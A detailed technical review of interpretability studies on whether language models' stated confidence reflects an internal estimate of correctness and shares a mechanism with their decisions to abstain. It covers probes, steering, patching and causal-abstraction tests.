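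The Brier score is the average squared difference between confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). Replacing the components' activations with an average gave Llama a lower calibration error than steering at moderate strength did (0.018 versus 0.063), but a worse Brier score (0.161 versus 0.146). Llama's confidence was therefore probably worse at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones after averaging than after steering.

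A further control tested whether the circuit responds to truth. Asked for Henry Feilden's occupation, Qwen answered "architect". The experimenters replaced this with the right answer, "politician", the equivalent "political leader", the plausible but wrong "priest", or the implausible "board game". Over many such questions, the measure of confidence fell by 8.5 logits with the right answer, 8.2 with an equivalent, 7.7 with a plausible wrong answer and 8.7 with an implausible one.

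The experimenters had selected cases where the fall for right answers occurred, so that result was guaranteed, but the other three results were not. In these cases the circuit supported high confidence in whatever the model had answered and low confidence in any replacement, true or false. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the circuit is largely insensitive to correctness.

That conclusion applies to the selected cases. When the experimenters repeated the search on wrong answers for which inserting the truth *raised* confidence, they found a circuit that shared none of its top ten components with the original. They treat this as evidence that the original circuit is specific to overconfidence. The result is also consistent with other components making the stated confidence respond to the truth.

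### Information that does not reach the report

Uninformative stated confidence would be less surprising if the model had no information about whether it was right. Miao and Ungar compared that information with stated confidence by training one probe to predict how often a model would solve a problem over 50 attempts, and another to predict the confidence it would state.

In Qwen2.5-7B, predicted and actual success rates had a correlation of 0.80. The two probes' directions were almost at right angles, with a cosine similarity below 0.04 at every layer. Miao and Ungar infer that the model represents its chance of being right separately from the confidence it states, and that overconfidence is a failure to read out information it already has.

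The angle alone does not establish this. In a space of several thousand dimensions, two random directions are also nearly at right angles, so the probes may have found different ways to read related information. For example, if two activations always had the same value, one probe could read the first and another the second, and their predictions would match perfectly even though their directions were at right angles.

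Miao and Ungar also compared ten directions for confidence with ten for accuracy and found the two sets about as far apart as random sets. But when they used differences between average activations instead of probe weights, the confidence and accuracy directions had a cosine similarity of up to 0.26, so the two signals were at least weakly related.

Their probes also used different prompts. They measured accuracy by asking the model to solve the problem, and confidence by asking whether it *could* solve the problem and telling it not to try. A model rating an answer it has already given may use information unavailable in this test, such as the evaluation stored after the answer in Gemma 3 27B.

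They then used the accuracy probe to choose a target confidence for each question and steered the model's stated confidence towards it. On mathematics problems, this reduced calibration error from 0.36 to 0.11 in Qwen and from 0.35 to 0.03 in Mistral 7B. Because the targets came from the probe, the result shows that useful information was available but not that the model had formed its own estimate. The probe might have been detecting how hard the problem looked.

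In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Cacioli found a similar gap in Gemma 3 4B, a much smaller relative of the model in the patching experiments. He asked the 4B model 1,000 trivia questions and had it give a confidence percentage with each answer. It gave near-maximum confidence 97.7% of the time but answered only 57% of the questions correctly. Stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.55. The spread of probability over possible first tokens scored 0.70, and the best probe, which read a middle layer at the last token of the answer, scored 0.84.

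He had preregistered a plan to train the model to report this information. He sampled ten answers to each of 2,000 other questions and set each question's target confidence by how many were right. The plan kept only questions on which the most common answer was correct, so nearly all the training examples had a target of 95%, and the model learned nothing about when to be unsure. The AUROC fell to 0.51, and the study failed under its preregistered rules.

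In a run he labels exploratory, Cacioli then trained the model on all 2,000 questions. The AUROC rose to 0.77, while a model trained on shuffled targets stayed at 0.50. The trained model almost always stated a confidence of either 5% or 95%. It was right 22% of the time when it stated 5% and 77% of the time when it stated 95%. Its accuracy also fell by 7.5 points, so the training had changed its answers as well as its stated confidence.

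The improvement shows that the model could give a better report than its original one. But the model had answered 85% of the training questions either correctly every time or incorrectly every time. Cacioli notes that it may have learned to recognise surface features of those two groups instead of estimating its chance of being right.

The study also reports an AUROC of 0.999 for agreement among ten samples. But the agreement score counts how many samples match the correct answer, which the model does not have, so it does not measure the model's knowledge.

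### Does reasoning before the report help?

A model that reasons before stating its confidence has more information to base it on than one that replies immediately. Podolak and Verma (2025) tested this in *Read Your Own Mind* with a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model. The model was regularly overconfident when it gave an answer and then a confidence figure, as it does by default. Forcing it to reason at length before the final answer made the figure much more reliable, even on simple factual questions that normally need no reasoning.

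They also gave the reasoning to a separate model, which arrived at very similar confidence figures from the text alone. The stated confidence could therefore summarize visible signs of doubt in the reasoning, such as how many alternative answers came up. This would partly fit the surface account, since the figure would depend on text. But the tested model generated those alternatives, and which ones it generates depends on its own uncertainty. Reasoning may help by putting that uncertainty into words that the model can use when it states its confidence.

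Newer results on reasoning are mixed. Reasoning improved DeepSeek-V3.2's calibration in the RiskEval experiments, but the model was still far too confident. Magistral Small rated nearly all its answers "Almost certain" even when its context included its reasoning.

Miao and Ungar report that reasoning makes confidence worse, which they call "reasoning contamination". When they asked a model both to rate its confidence and to solve the problem, the cosine between the directions for confidence and accuracy fell as low as −0.63. But the prompt asked for the rating before the solution, and they took the activations from the end of the prompt, before the model had written either. The result therefore concerns how a model prepares for two tasks at once, and does not contradict the finding that reasoning first can help.

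### Can a biased report still reflect an internal evaluation?

An overconfident report can still depend on an internal evaluation. Suppose a model's stated confidence is 0.7 + 0.3e, where e is an internal estimate of its chance of being right. It would state 0.76 when e is 0.2 and 0.94 when e is 0.8. Both figures are too high, but they rank the answers in the same order as e. A persona or a note in the prompt could raise or lower the 0.7 without changing that order.

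The better test is therefore whether stated confidence distinguishes right answers from wrong ones under a fixed prompt. It did so moderately well in Kim and Kang's models, with an average AUROC of 0.70, but barely in Gemma 3 4B before training. The reply is reasonable for Kim and Kang's models but has little support in Gemma.

An internal process supports the comparison account only if it varies with the model's chance of being right. A circuit that inflates confidence is internal, but so is every process by which a model produces text. For example, a component that added the same amount to every confidence figure would help cause the report without estimating anything.

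In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, the circuit varies mainly with whether the answer is the one the model gave. The circuit could help a model judge answers supplied by others, since the model's own answer is some guide to the truth. But it can't separate the model's right answers from its wrong ones unless it also reflects how strongly the model favoured each answer.

The surface account still largely explains the *level* of stated confidence, which depends heavily on the prompt and the form of the answer. It explains less well all the variation between answers. It cannot easily explain why Gemma 3 27B's rating changes when researchers insert a stored activation from another question but leave the visible text the same.

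It is harder to tell whether the internal evaluation measures correctness or only plausibility. The same Gemma model was fairly good at rejecting plausible wrong answers when asked whether they were right, but Kim and Kang's smaller models gave such answers almost as much confidence as right ones. Model size, the choice of questions or the form of the request could explain the difference. To find out, an experimenter could take questions that one model always answers correctly, supply plausible wrong answers, and ask the model for both a yes-or-no judgement and a confidence figure. If the model rejected the answers but still gave them high confidence, the problem would be in how it produces the figure.

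*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* proposes that stated confidence reflects an internal readiness to commit to an answer, while token probabilities follow correctness more closely. If so, stated confidence could be useful for predicting whether the model will give an answer, even if it is a poor guide to whether that answer is right.

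## Do stated confidence and the decision to answer draw on the same internal state?

Stated confidence helps predict whether a model will abstain even when token-probability confidence is already known. In the abstention study, Kumaran and colleagues had GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B rate their confidence in their answers before any prompt mentioned abstaining. These ratings had a correlation of only about 0.3 to 0.4 with token-probability confidence. In all four models, the two measures together predicted abstention better than either did alone, whether or not the prompt later gave a threshold. Stated confidence improved the predictions even though it separated right answers from wrong ones less well than token probability did.

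A single internal confidence could produce these results if the rating and the token probability are both noisy measurements of it. If the noise in each has nearly twice the variance of the confidence itself, the two measurements correlate at about 0.35. Each would still help predict a decision based on that confidence, because two noisy measurements together give a better estimate than one.

Kumaran and colleagues looked for a common source in Gemma's activations at the last token before its answer, after it had read the question and the options. Linear probes there explained 39% of the variance in the rating the model later gave and 58% of the variance in its token-probability confidence. The probes explained 27 percentage points more of the variance in the rating than token probability did, and 45 points more of the variance in token probability than the rating did. Adding either measure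 to the activations improved the predictions by less than 0.3 points. Probes at the end of the question, before the options, explained almost nothing, so the topic of the question could not account for these results alone. The researchers conclude that both measures reflect part of a richer internal representation.

The 58% is less surprising than the 39% because the model computes its token probabilities from this position, so a probe there should recover much of them. The rating comes from a later prompt, and the model may not use the information the probe found. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* used free-text answers and found that steering Gemma 3 27B just before its answer did not significantly change its rating. It also found that probes could predict the rating at a control position where steering had no effect. Multiple-choice answers may differ, but a successful probe at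 this position does not show that the rating depends on the information there.

### A rating first and a decision later

Dharshan Kumaran, who was also lead author on the abstention study, compared the two measures more closely in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*. He adapted a task in which a rat judges which of two smells dominates a mixture, then either waits for a delayed reward or gives up and starts a new trial.

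In the version for language models, the model first answers a question, then rates its confidence in that answer in response to a separate prompt. Neither prompt mentions abstaining. A third prompt contains the question and the model's answer, and the model chooses whether to give the answer to the user or abstain. Because the model rates its confidence before it is given this choice, the rating cannot be a justification of the decision.

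Kumaran tested Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B, GPT-4o and Qwen 3 235B without reasoning, on a four-option version of SimpleQA and ten-option science and mathematics questions from MMLU-Pro. He collected ratings on the ten-class scale and, separately, as numbers from 0 to 100.

Every model abstained more often after wrong answers than after right ones, but the difference was sometimes small. On SimpleQA, GPT-4o abstained after 65% of its right answers and 85% of its wrong ones. Gemma 4 abstained after 14.1% of its right answers and 16.9% of its wrong ones, so its decisions were only weakly related to whether it was right.

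### The decision–truth gap

The *decision–truth gap* is a confidence measure's AUROC for predicting the later decision minus its AUROC for predicting correctness. For example, a measure with an AUROC of 0.80 for abstention and 0.55 for correctness has a gap of +0.25. The table gives the gaps for the four models.

| Model and benchmark | Ten-class rating | Rating from 0 to 100 | Token probability |
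|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B, SimpleQA | +0.23 | +0.23 | +0.14 |
| Gemma 4 31B, SimpleQA | +0.26 | +0.10 | −0.04 |
| GPT-4o, SimpleQA | +0.12 | +0.24 | +0.10 |
| Qwen 3 235B, SimpleQA | +0.10 | +0.25 | −0.06 |
| Gemma 3 27B, MMLU-Pro | +0.12 | −0.05 | +0.02 |
| Gemma 4 31B, MMLU-Pro | +0.18 | −0.01 | +0.02 |
| GPT-4o, MMLU-Pro | +0.14 | +0.20 | +0.02 |
| Qwen 3 235B, MMLU-Pro | +0.05 | +0.14 | −0.05 |

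Stated confidence usually predicted the decision to answer much better than it predicted correctness. The gap between the two averaged +0.16 across 46 combinations of model (including reasoning models), benchmark, prompt and rating scale. For token probability, the average gap was indistinguishable from zero. The pattern also held when Kumaran removed the cautionary wording from the decision prompt.

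The contrast is less clear on SimpleQA than in the averages. Token probability had a gap of +0.14 in Gemma 3 and +0.10 in GPT-4o, and neither confidence interval included zero. In GPT-4o, the gap for the ten-class rating was only 0.02 larger than the gap for token probability.

A positive gap also does not show that a rating measures something other than the chance of being right. Suppose a model's stated confidence is perfectly calibrated and spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the model answers whenever that confidence is above a fixed threshold. Its confidence predicts its decisions perfectly, with an AUROC of 1, but predicts correctness with an AUROC of only 0.83, because an answer with a 70% chance of being right is still wrong 30% of the time. The gap is +0.17, about the same as the average that Kumaran found, even though this model's confidence equals its chance of being right.

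### Removing what token probability explains

*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* acknowledges that the gap alone cannot answer this question, and compares two explanations for the gap. In the first, stated confidence is a noisy reading of the evidence that the answer is right. In the second, it is the sum of that evidence and a separate readiness to commit that is unrelated to correctness. In both, the model abstains when the resulting signal falls below a threshold.

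To separate them, Kumaran used token probability as a stand-in for the evidence. He fitted a line that predicted stated confidence from token probability, then subtracted the prediction from the stated confidence to get a *residual*. If the line predicts 0.80 and the stated confidence is 0.65, the residual is −0.15. He reasoned that if stated confidence contains only evidence and noise, the residual should be noise and predict neither the decision nor correctness. If stated confidence also contains a readiness to commit, the residual should predict the decision but not correctness.

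The results fit the second prediction. For the ten-class rating, the residual predicted abstention with a median AUROC of 0.64 and correctness with a median of 0.49. It predicted abstention in all eight combinations of model and benchmark, though only weakly for GPT-4o on SimpleQA (0.54). The reverse subtraction removed the rating's contribution from token probability, and that residual still predicted both correctness (0.69) and abstention (0.63). Token probability therefore also had its own connection to the decision, almost as strong as stated confidence did.

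As described, though, the test doesn't separate the two accounts. If the model abstains when a noisy signal falls below a threshold, the noise helps determine the decision. When the evidence is middling, the model answers if the noise is positive and abstains if it is negative. If evidence and noise follow bell curves of equal width and the model commits to half its answers, the noise alone predicts the decision with an AUROC of 0.83, even though it is unrelated to correctness. The noise would fail to predict the decision only if it affected the rating but not the signal behind the decision.

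The residual analysis shows that the rating and the decision share something that token probability does not capture. It could be a readiness to commit, or an error in the model's estimate of its chance of being right. For example, if Gemma rated answers by how plausible they looked, it would give a correct but odd-looking answer a low rating and then withhold it. The shared component would have little relation to correctness, but it would still be part of the model's estimate of correctness. Kumaran allows for this, saying that a poorly calibrated estimate of being right can still count as confidence.

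The analysis is more useful as evidence against the simpler possibility that the rating and token probability are two noisy measurements of the same confidence. If they were, the rating would carry some information about that confidence that token probability missed, and the residual should predict correctness slightly better than chance, which it generally did not.

In several cases, the residual predicted correctness worse than chance, and Kumaran treats this reversal as especially strong evidence against a pure evidence account. But the subtraction can produce a reversal by itself when a model gives nearly every answer the same rating. It takes more from answers with higher token probability, so the residual ranks the answers in almost exactly the reverse order of token probability. For example, almost 99% of Gemma 4's numerical ratings on MMLU-Pro were 100, and the residual predicted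 correctness with an AUROC of 0.22. Token probability had an AUROC of 0.79, so exactly reversing its ranking would give 0.21. The ten-class ratings varied more, but the same effect could have lowered the residual's AUROC for them too.

A joint regression, which does not depend on ranking residuals, supports the conclusion better. Token probability alone accounted for 42% to 87% of the explained variation in correctness, while the median contribution unique to a stated measure was only 2%. For abstention, the measures shared 35% to 56% of the explained variation, and the stronger of the two ratings uniquely contributed another 16% to 64%. Controlling for the difficulty of SimpleQA questions, in addition to correctness and token probability, changed little about how well the ratings predicted abstention.

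The rating and the decision may also be correlated because their prompts are similar. Both prompts show the question, the options and the model's previous answer, and ask the model to judge that answer. Token probability comes from the earlier prompt, in which the model chose the answer. A tendency to favour familiar-looking answers could therefore affect the rating and the decision without affecting token probability in the same way.

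This explanation fits the earlier study by Kumaran and colleagues less well, because the models abstained by choosing a fifth option while answering. Ratings from a separate prompt still helped predict those choices. The comparison in the later study would be fairer if it included a token probability from a prompt that also showed the answer, such as the probability of "yes" when the model is asked whether its answer is right.

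### Reasoning models

Kumaran repeated the task with four reasoning models: Gemini 3 Flash, Kimi K2 Think, GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen 3 235B with reasoning turned on. He kept SimpleQA and MMLU-Pro and added hard questions from SuperGPQA, which covers many graduate-level subjects, and Humanity's Last Exam, for which the models wrote their own answers. Across the 16 combinations of model and benchmark, accuracy ranged from 7% to 94% and abstention from 4% to 46%.

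The gap for stated confidence was positive in 15 of the 16 combinations, with a median of +0.16. The gap therefore does not depend on limiting the model to a single-token answer or giving it a list of options.

Token probability was a poor measure of evidence in these models. A reasoning model has usually settled on an answer before it finishes reasoning, so the answer it finally writes has a probability near 1. Kumaran therefore cut the reasoning off at 95% of its length on SimpleQA and MMLU-Pro and asked for the current answer. On SuperGPQA he had to wait until the end of the reasoning, because the models often had not settled on an option by the 95% point. He could obtain token probabilities for only seven of the 16 combinations.

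In four of those seven, stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better than token probability did. For Qwen on MMLU-Pro, the AUROC was 0.70 for stated confidence and 0.54 for token probability. After Kumaran controlled for correctness and token probability, stated confidence kept a median of 87% of its ability to predict abstention. This is weaker evidence than the corresponding result for the other models, because controlling for a measure that carries little information cannot remove much. Kumaran therefore calls token probability only a partial reference in reasoning models.

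The rating and the decision may also be linked because the model's written reasoning appeared in both prompts. A phrase such as "I'm not sure about this date" could lead the model to give a low rating and then to abstain. Podolak and Verma found that a separate model could produce similar confidence figures from the reasoning text alone. An experimenter could likewise ask a separate model to read the reasoning and decide whether to release the answer. If its decisions matched the original model's, the text would explain much of the link without a private internal state.

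### Predicting the decision from the state after the answer

Kumaran also tested whether activations in Gemma 3 and Gemma 4 predict the later decision to answer or abstain. He showed the model each of 2,000 SimpleQA questions with its answer and recorded the activations at the token right after the answer, where earlier interventions on Gemma 3 had affected the stated confidence. At that point the model had not yet seen any instructions about abstaining. He then trained one probe to predict whether the answer was right and another to predict whether the model would later withhold it.

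In Gemma 4, the decision probe reached an AUROC of 0.94 and the correctness probe about 0.66. Both ratings and token probability together predicted the decision with an AUROC of about 0.82, so the activations contained information about the decision that those measures lacked. Results were similar in Gemma 3, with 0.95 for the decision and 0.64 for correctness.

For Gemma 3, the probe's advantage over the three measures combined is probably closer to 0.16 than to 0.30. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* reports 0.65 for the combination, which implies the larger advantage, but it also reports that the ten-class rating alone predicted the same model's abstentions at 0.79. A combination should do at least about as well as its best part, so 0.79 is probably the fairer comparison.

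Kumaran interprets the activations as a readiness to commit that forms after the answer but before the decision prompt. The information is certainly present at that point, but this does not mean that the model has already decided, or even begun to evaluate the answer in order to decide.

The models without reasoning always chose the most probable output, and only the question, the options and the answer varied in the decision prompt, so these three determined the decision almost completely. All three were already in the context when Kumaran recorded the activations. A probe could therefore predict the decision from features of this text, such as an obscure subject or an unusual option, even if the model only later treated them as reasons to abstain.

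This also makes the comparison between 0.94 and 0.66 uneven. We would expect a model's activations to predict its own later output better than they predict correctness, which depends on facts the model may not know. A useful comparison would be another judgement that the model makes later about the same text, such as whether a question is suitable for a school quiz. If a probe predicted that judgement at 0.94 too, the abstention result would be weak evidence of commitment.

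As a control, Kumaran trained the same probes at the last token of the question, where the decision probe reached 0.68. He concludes that the signal mostly appears after the model has committed to an answer. But this control position comes before both the options and the answer, so the improvement could come from either. In the earlier study, Kumaran and colleagues found that Gemma 3's activations after the options but before the answer already helped predict abstention, which suggests that the options account for at least part of the improvement. Probing between the options and the answer in the new experiment would show how much the answer adds.

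The two probes' directions were almost at right angles, with a cosine similarity of −0.01 in Gemma 4 and about −0.02 in Gemma 3. As with Miao and Ungar's probes, this is weak evidence that the signals are separate. It is consistent with the finding that decisions were only weakly related to correctness, but adds little to it.

Gemma 4's activations fell into two groups along the decision direction. The smaller group contained 15.7% of the questions, close to the model's abstention rate of 15.3%. Kumaran describes this split as a nearly categorical signal to commit or abstain.

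However, a probe with thousands of inputs can separate two groups of questions it was trained on even if the activations do not naturally form groups. The description of this analysis does not specify whether the probe was trained on the same questions. The centres of the groups were 3.06 standard deviations apart. Two bell curves that far apart would give an AUROC of about 0.98, but the probe reached 0.94 on questions kept out of training. Some of the separation may therefore come from fitting the probe to its training questions.

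The decision also depends on the wording of the later prompt. Removing the cautionary wording roughly halved GPT-4o's abstention rate on SimpleQA. If GPT-4o has a similar state after its answer, that state cannot determine the decision by itself. The state could hold a graded evaluation, and the later prompt could set how high that evaluation must be for the model to answer. To test this in Gemma, an experimenter could train the probe on decisions made under the cautious prompt and check whether it ranks questions equally well under the neutral one.

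### Steering with the part specific to stated confidence

Only an intervention can show whether the decision to answer depends on anything related to stated confidence. The earlier abstention steering used a vector built from the probability of the abstain option. Kumaran instead built one vector for stated confidence and another for token probability. He recorded activations at the post-answer position, with no abstain option in the prompt, and built each vector by contrasting the activations for the 100 highest-confidence questions with those for the 100 lowest-confidence questions.

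In Gemma 4, the stated-confidence vector **s** and the token-probability vector had a cosine similarity of 0.35 to 0.48 in the layers that best predicted abstention. To isolate what was specific to stated confidence, Kumaran removed the part of **s** that pointed along the token-probability vector. This left **s** − (**s** · **u**)**u**, where **u** is the token-probability vector scaled to length 1. He also did the reverse, to get a vector specific to token probability.

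He then added or subtracted each vector at the last token of the decision prompt, on 200 questions not used to build the vectors. Subtracting the vector specific to stated confidence made Gemma 4 abstain more, and adding it made the model abstain slightly less. The vector specific to token probability also changed how often the model abstained.

This is the best evidence so far that stated confidence and the decision to answer share an internal basis. Unlike the vector in the earlier experiment, this one could not have encoded a preference for an abstain option, because it came from a context that did not mention abstaining.

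However, the effect was clear in only one direction. Gemma 4 abstained on about 15% of questions without steering, so adding the vector could lower the rate by at most about 15 percentage points. Kumaran plausibly suggests that this limit explains the small effect. Even so, a clear effect in one direction is weaker evidence against general disruption than the opposite effects in the earlier abstention experiment.

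The vector was also large, at 12% of the length of the residual stream, which is twice the highest strength used in the earlier abstention experiment. Kumaran chose the smallest strength that reliably changed behaviour. His description of the steering includes no control with random vectors of the same length. A fall in abstention is hard to detect in a less cautious model, so a prompt that made Gemma 4 abstain on about half the questions would allow a better test.

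He built the vector from the state just after the answer but added it at the end of the decision prompt, where the model produces its choice. The result shows that the decision responds to this direction at that position, but not that the model normally carries the information there from the post-answer position. The decision prompt also contains the model's previous answer, so he could have steered only at the token just after that answer.

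Making two vectors perpendicular also does not guarantee that one is free of information about token probability, because the model may represent token probability along several directions and the procedure removes only one. Checking whether the steering changed the probabilities of the answer options would help test for this. The experiment measured only abstention, so it does not show that the same steering would have changed Gemma 4's stated confidence.

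Kumaran did not run this test on Gemma 3, where the two vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.80. Removing the shared part would have left a vector 60% as long as the original, and more of it would probably have been noise. The evidence that a component specific to stated confidence affects the decision therefore comes from one model. The overlap also means that, in the layers that best predicted Gemma 3's decisions, activations differed between answers with high and low stated confidence in much the same way as between answers with high and low token probability.

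### Do token probabilities measure the evidence for an answer?

The residual analysis uses token probability to represent the evidence for an answer, so the residual may contain any evidence that token probability misses. In *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models*, Kumaran and colleagues tested whether the difference between the logits of two answers behaves as a measure of evidence should.

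They used simple images and controlled the strength of the evidence in them. In one task, the model had to pick which of two patches had the higher contrast. They kept the difference in contrast fixed while varying irrelevant details, such as the random noise in the image and the exact position of the patches. A language model produces the same logits every time it is given the same image, so varying these details took the place of the random variation that occurs when a person or an animal sees the same stimulus twice.

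Besides the opposite trends on right and wrong answers described earlier, the researchers looked for two other patterns. The model's choices and the logit difference should both follow the strength of the evidence. Among images with equally strong evidence, a right answer should be more likely when the logit difference is larger.

Qwen 2.5 7B passed all of these tests in all three visual tasks. In the contrast task, the logit difference predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.91, versus 0.86 for evidence strength alone. As the evidence got stronger, the logit difference rose for right answers (slope +8.08) and fell for wrong ones (slope −1.11). The comparison among images with equally strong evidence matters most, because it shows that the logit difference reflects how the evidence in a particular image affected the model, as well as the general difficulty of the task.

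Logit differences can also reflect preferences unrelated to the evidence. In a task about which of two circles was larger, Qwen was strongly biased against answering "below" and would have chosen it only about 12.5% of the time when the circles were the same size. A model could similarly prefer one option number in a multiple-choice test, and dividing all the logits by a temperature would not remove that preference.

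Factual questions also differ from these images in the kind of mistakes they produce. When an easy image is misjudged, the wrong answer usually seemed only slightly more likely than the right one. On a factual question, a model may have learned a common misconception and give it a very high probability. That probability could accurately reflect what the model has learned and still be a poor guide to the truth. The visual experiments therefore support treating token probability as evidence in some settings, but they do not show that it captures all the relevant evidence about remembered facts.

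On the questions in the residual analysis, token probability was a far from perfect predictor of correctness, with AUROCs from 0.62 to 0.80. GPT-4o's AUROC on SimpleQA was 0.74, well below the 0.90 that Kumaran and colleagues had reported for the same model on questions from the same benchmark. The later paper does not discuss the difference.

The probes in Gemma 4 give some reassurance that little evidence was missing. The correctness probe reached about 0.66 at the post-answer position, the same as token probability on those questions, so it did not detect much better information in a simple form about whether the model was right. In Cacioli's experiment, where the smaller Gemma 3 4B wrote its own answers, a probe separated right from wrong much better than the spread of token probabilities did. Token probability therefore seems a more reasonable measure of all the evidence for Gemma 4's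 multiple-choice answers than for free-text answers, where a residual could still contain information about the truth.

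## What evidence would establish one shared mechanism?

Steering along a direction derived from stated confidence changed how often Gemma 4 31B abstained, so its stated confidence and its decisions to abstain have something in common. The model may form one confidence estimate that both depend on. Or it may form a separate estimate for each, and the direction may have included parts of both estimates.

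### One variable for confidence, another for the threshold

Let C be the model's internal confidence in its answer, and T its internal record of the threshold. The model's stated confidence and its decision to answer share a mechanism if C affects both and T affects only the decision. The model then answers when C exceeds T, and it states a higher confidence when C is higher, whatever T is.

Changing C should therefore change both the stated confidence and the decision, while changing T should change only the decision. Raising C and T by the same amount should not change the decision. A low C should have the same effect whether it is low because the question is hard or because an experimenter lowered it.

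The last prediction allows a check on the size of an effect. In the comparison account's formula, with a threshold of 70 and a policy temperature of 10, the model abstains 27% of the time when its confidence C is 80 and 50% of the time when C is 70. Suppose an intervention lowers stated confidence as much as a natural fall in C from 80 to 70. Abstention should then rise from 27% to about 50%. If it rises to 80%, the intervention has also affected the decision in some other way.

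This definition excludes the weaker case where the model computes one confidence for the rating and another for the decision, both from the same evidence, such as how easily it recalled the answer. The rating and the decision would still be correlated, and damaging the evidence would impair both. Only an intervention on one of the two confidences would show that they are separate. The definition allows copies, since a transformer can pass C from one token position to several others. C is still one variable if changing the original changes every copy.

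Causal attention prevents later tokens from affecting activations at earlier positions, which makes a direct test possible. An experimenter can use two prompts that are identical through the post-answer position, after which one asks for a rating and the other lets the model answer or abstain. The experimenter can then make the same change at that position in both prompts and measure its effect on each output. The experiments on Gemma did not do this. The rating experiments intervened just after the answer in Gemma 3, while the separated steering experiments intervened at the end of the decision prompt in Gemma 4.

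### Testing an algorithm by swapping its variables

*Causal abstraction* is a theory of when a simple algorithm describes what a network computes. A researcher proposes an algorithm with variables such as C and T, and says which activations correspond to each. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) sets out the theory and its central test, the *interchange intervention*.

In this form of patching, the experimenter copies only the activations that correspond to one variable from one run into another. Making the same swap in the algorithm gives a predicted output. *Interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of swaps in which the network's output matches this prediction. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) explains that, for large models, researchers aim for an approximate match.

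Wu, Geiger and colleagues applied this test in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) to a task that resembles following a stated threshold. They told Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter model, to say yes if a price lay between two limits and no otherwise. Alpaca was right 85% of the time.

Suppose the limits are $1.30 and $8.55 and the price is $9.50. The price passes the lower-limit check but fails the upper-limit check, so the answer is no. In a second prompt, the limits are $4.00 and $8.00 and the price is $2.50. This price passes the upper-limit check but fails the lower-limit check, so the answer is also no. If the model stores the two results separately, inserting the second prompt's upper-limit result into the first run should produce a yes. A swap that only carried over the second prompt's answer would still produce a no.

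The researchers tried four algorithms that all solve the task perfectly, so correct answers alone could not show which one Alpaca used. Because a variable can be spread over many neurons, they trained a rotation of Alpaca's 4,096-dimensional activations to find the directions that best matched each algorithm.

| What the algorithm stores | Best accuracy after swaps | Accuracy with a random rotation |
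|---|---|---|
| Whether the price passes the lower limit | 0.90 | About 0.50 |
| Whether it passes each limit | 0.86 | About 0.50 |
| The midpoint between the limits | 0.70 | About 0.60 |
| The two limits as one interval | 0.72 | About 0.60 |

The algorithms that check the price against the limits fit much better than the others. Directions trained with limits of $5.49 and $8.49 also worked with limits of $2.51 and $5.51. Accuracy was still 0.83 when Wu and colleagues put irrelevant text before the instruction, or asked for "True" or "False" instead of "yes" or "no".

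These transfer tests matter because a flexible search can find apparent structure by chance. In a model with random weights, which could not do the task, the search found directions that were up to 69% accurate, about the same as always giving the most common output. Their accuracy fell to zero in the transfer tests.

The Alpaca result is a good precedent for the comparison account, but it shows only where the model represents the outcome of each comparison, not where it represents the limits. The search covered only the tokens from the first digit of the price onwards, so it could not have found limits stored earlier, with the instruction. A yes-or-no record that the model is "confident enough" could determine whether it answers but could not produce a rating on a ten-class scale, so a shared mechanism needs a graded confidence that exists before the comparison. The price task is also simpler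 because both numbers appear in the prompt, whereas a model has to work out its own confidence.

### What each test would rule out

The easiest test is to train a probe to predict confidence ratings and then, without retraining it, use it to predict which questions the model declines under a differently worded prompt. If this worked, the probe could not be relying on anything specific to the rating prompt. But it might still rely on the topic of the question, and the model might not use the information the probe detects when deciding whether to answer. The probes that predicted abstention in Gemma 3 and Gemma 4 were trained on the abstentions themselves, so they do not provide this test.

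Steering can test whether the model uses the same internal signal for its confidence ratings and its decisions to answer. If it does, a vector built from high and low ratings should change decisions, and a vector built from answered and declined questions should change ratings. If the rating vector changes decisions but the decision vector doesn't change ratings, the decision vector may mostly represent general caution, which affects whether the model answers but not how it rates its answer.

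An experimenter can replace the activations from one answer with those from donor answers the model rated 20, 40, 60 and 80. If one mechanism controls both stated confidence and the decision to answer, the recipient's rating and its chance of answering should both rise with the donor's rating. General disruption would not produce this pattern. The donors should be different answers to the recipient's own question, to rule out differences in topic. Kumaran and colleagues swapped activations in Gemma 3, but they measured only ratings and took donors from other questions.

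Ablation tests whether the ratings and the decisions both depend on C. If they do, replacing the activations that hold C with an average should make the ratings less informative and the decisions less selective. If only the ratings get worse, the decisions have another source. If neither gets worse, the model may have another route, since Kumaran and colleagues regard stored retrieval as the main but not the only source of a rating.

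Each intervention also needs random-vector and unrelated-refusal controls, which the abstention steering in Gemma 3 lacked. Ratings need a further control, such as asking the model to rate how interesting the question is on the same ten-class scale. If a "high-confidence" vector raises that rating too, it may simply favour the top of the scale.

The last test is to look for *dissociations*, interventions that change one output but not the other. Some dissociations are compatible with a shared mechanism. Changing the threshold should change only the decision, and telling the model to sound modest might change only the rating. In both cases, C stays the same and a later step changes.

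If an intervention lowers every rating but leaves the questions ranked in the same order, it has probably changed how the model expresses C. If it changes which questions get low ratings, but the model still declines the same ones, the dissociation is more serious, because the rating and the decision probably depend on different estimates.

### Swapping only the threshold

The following experiment is a proposal, not a published study. It would test whether a model stores a threshold and compares its confidence with that threshold.

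The threshold comes before the question in the prompt, so with causal attention, the activations at the threshold instruction cannot contain information about the question or the model's confidence in its answer. The experimenter records these activations in a run with a threshold of 80 and inserts them into a run with a threshold of 60.

The swap should begin at a middle layer and use as few directions as possible, because inserting the donor prompt's activations at the first layer would amount to editing the text. Researchers could check that these directions encode the value and not the digits "80" by writing the threshold in the donor prompt as "four times out of five".

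Suppose the model's confidence in its answer is 70. It should answer at a threshold of 60 and abstain at 80. After the swap, the prompt still gives a threshold of 60, but the model should abstain. It should still state a confidence of 70, and it should still answer a question on which its confidence is 90.

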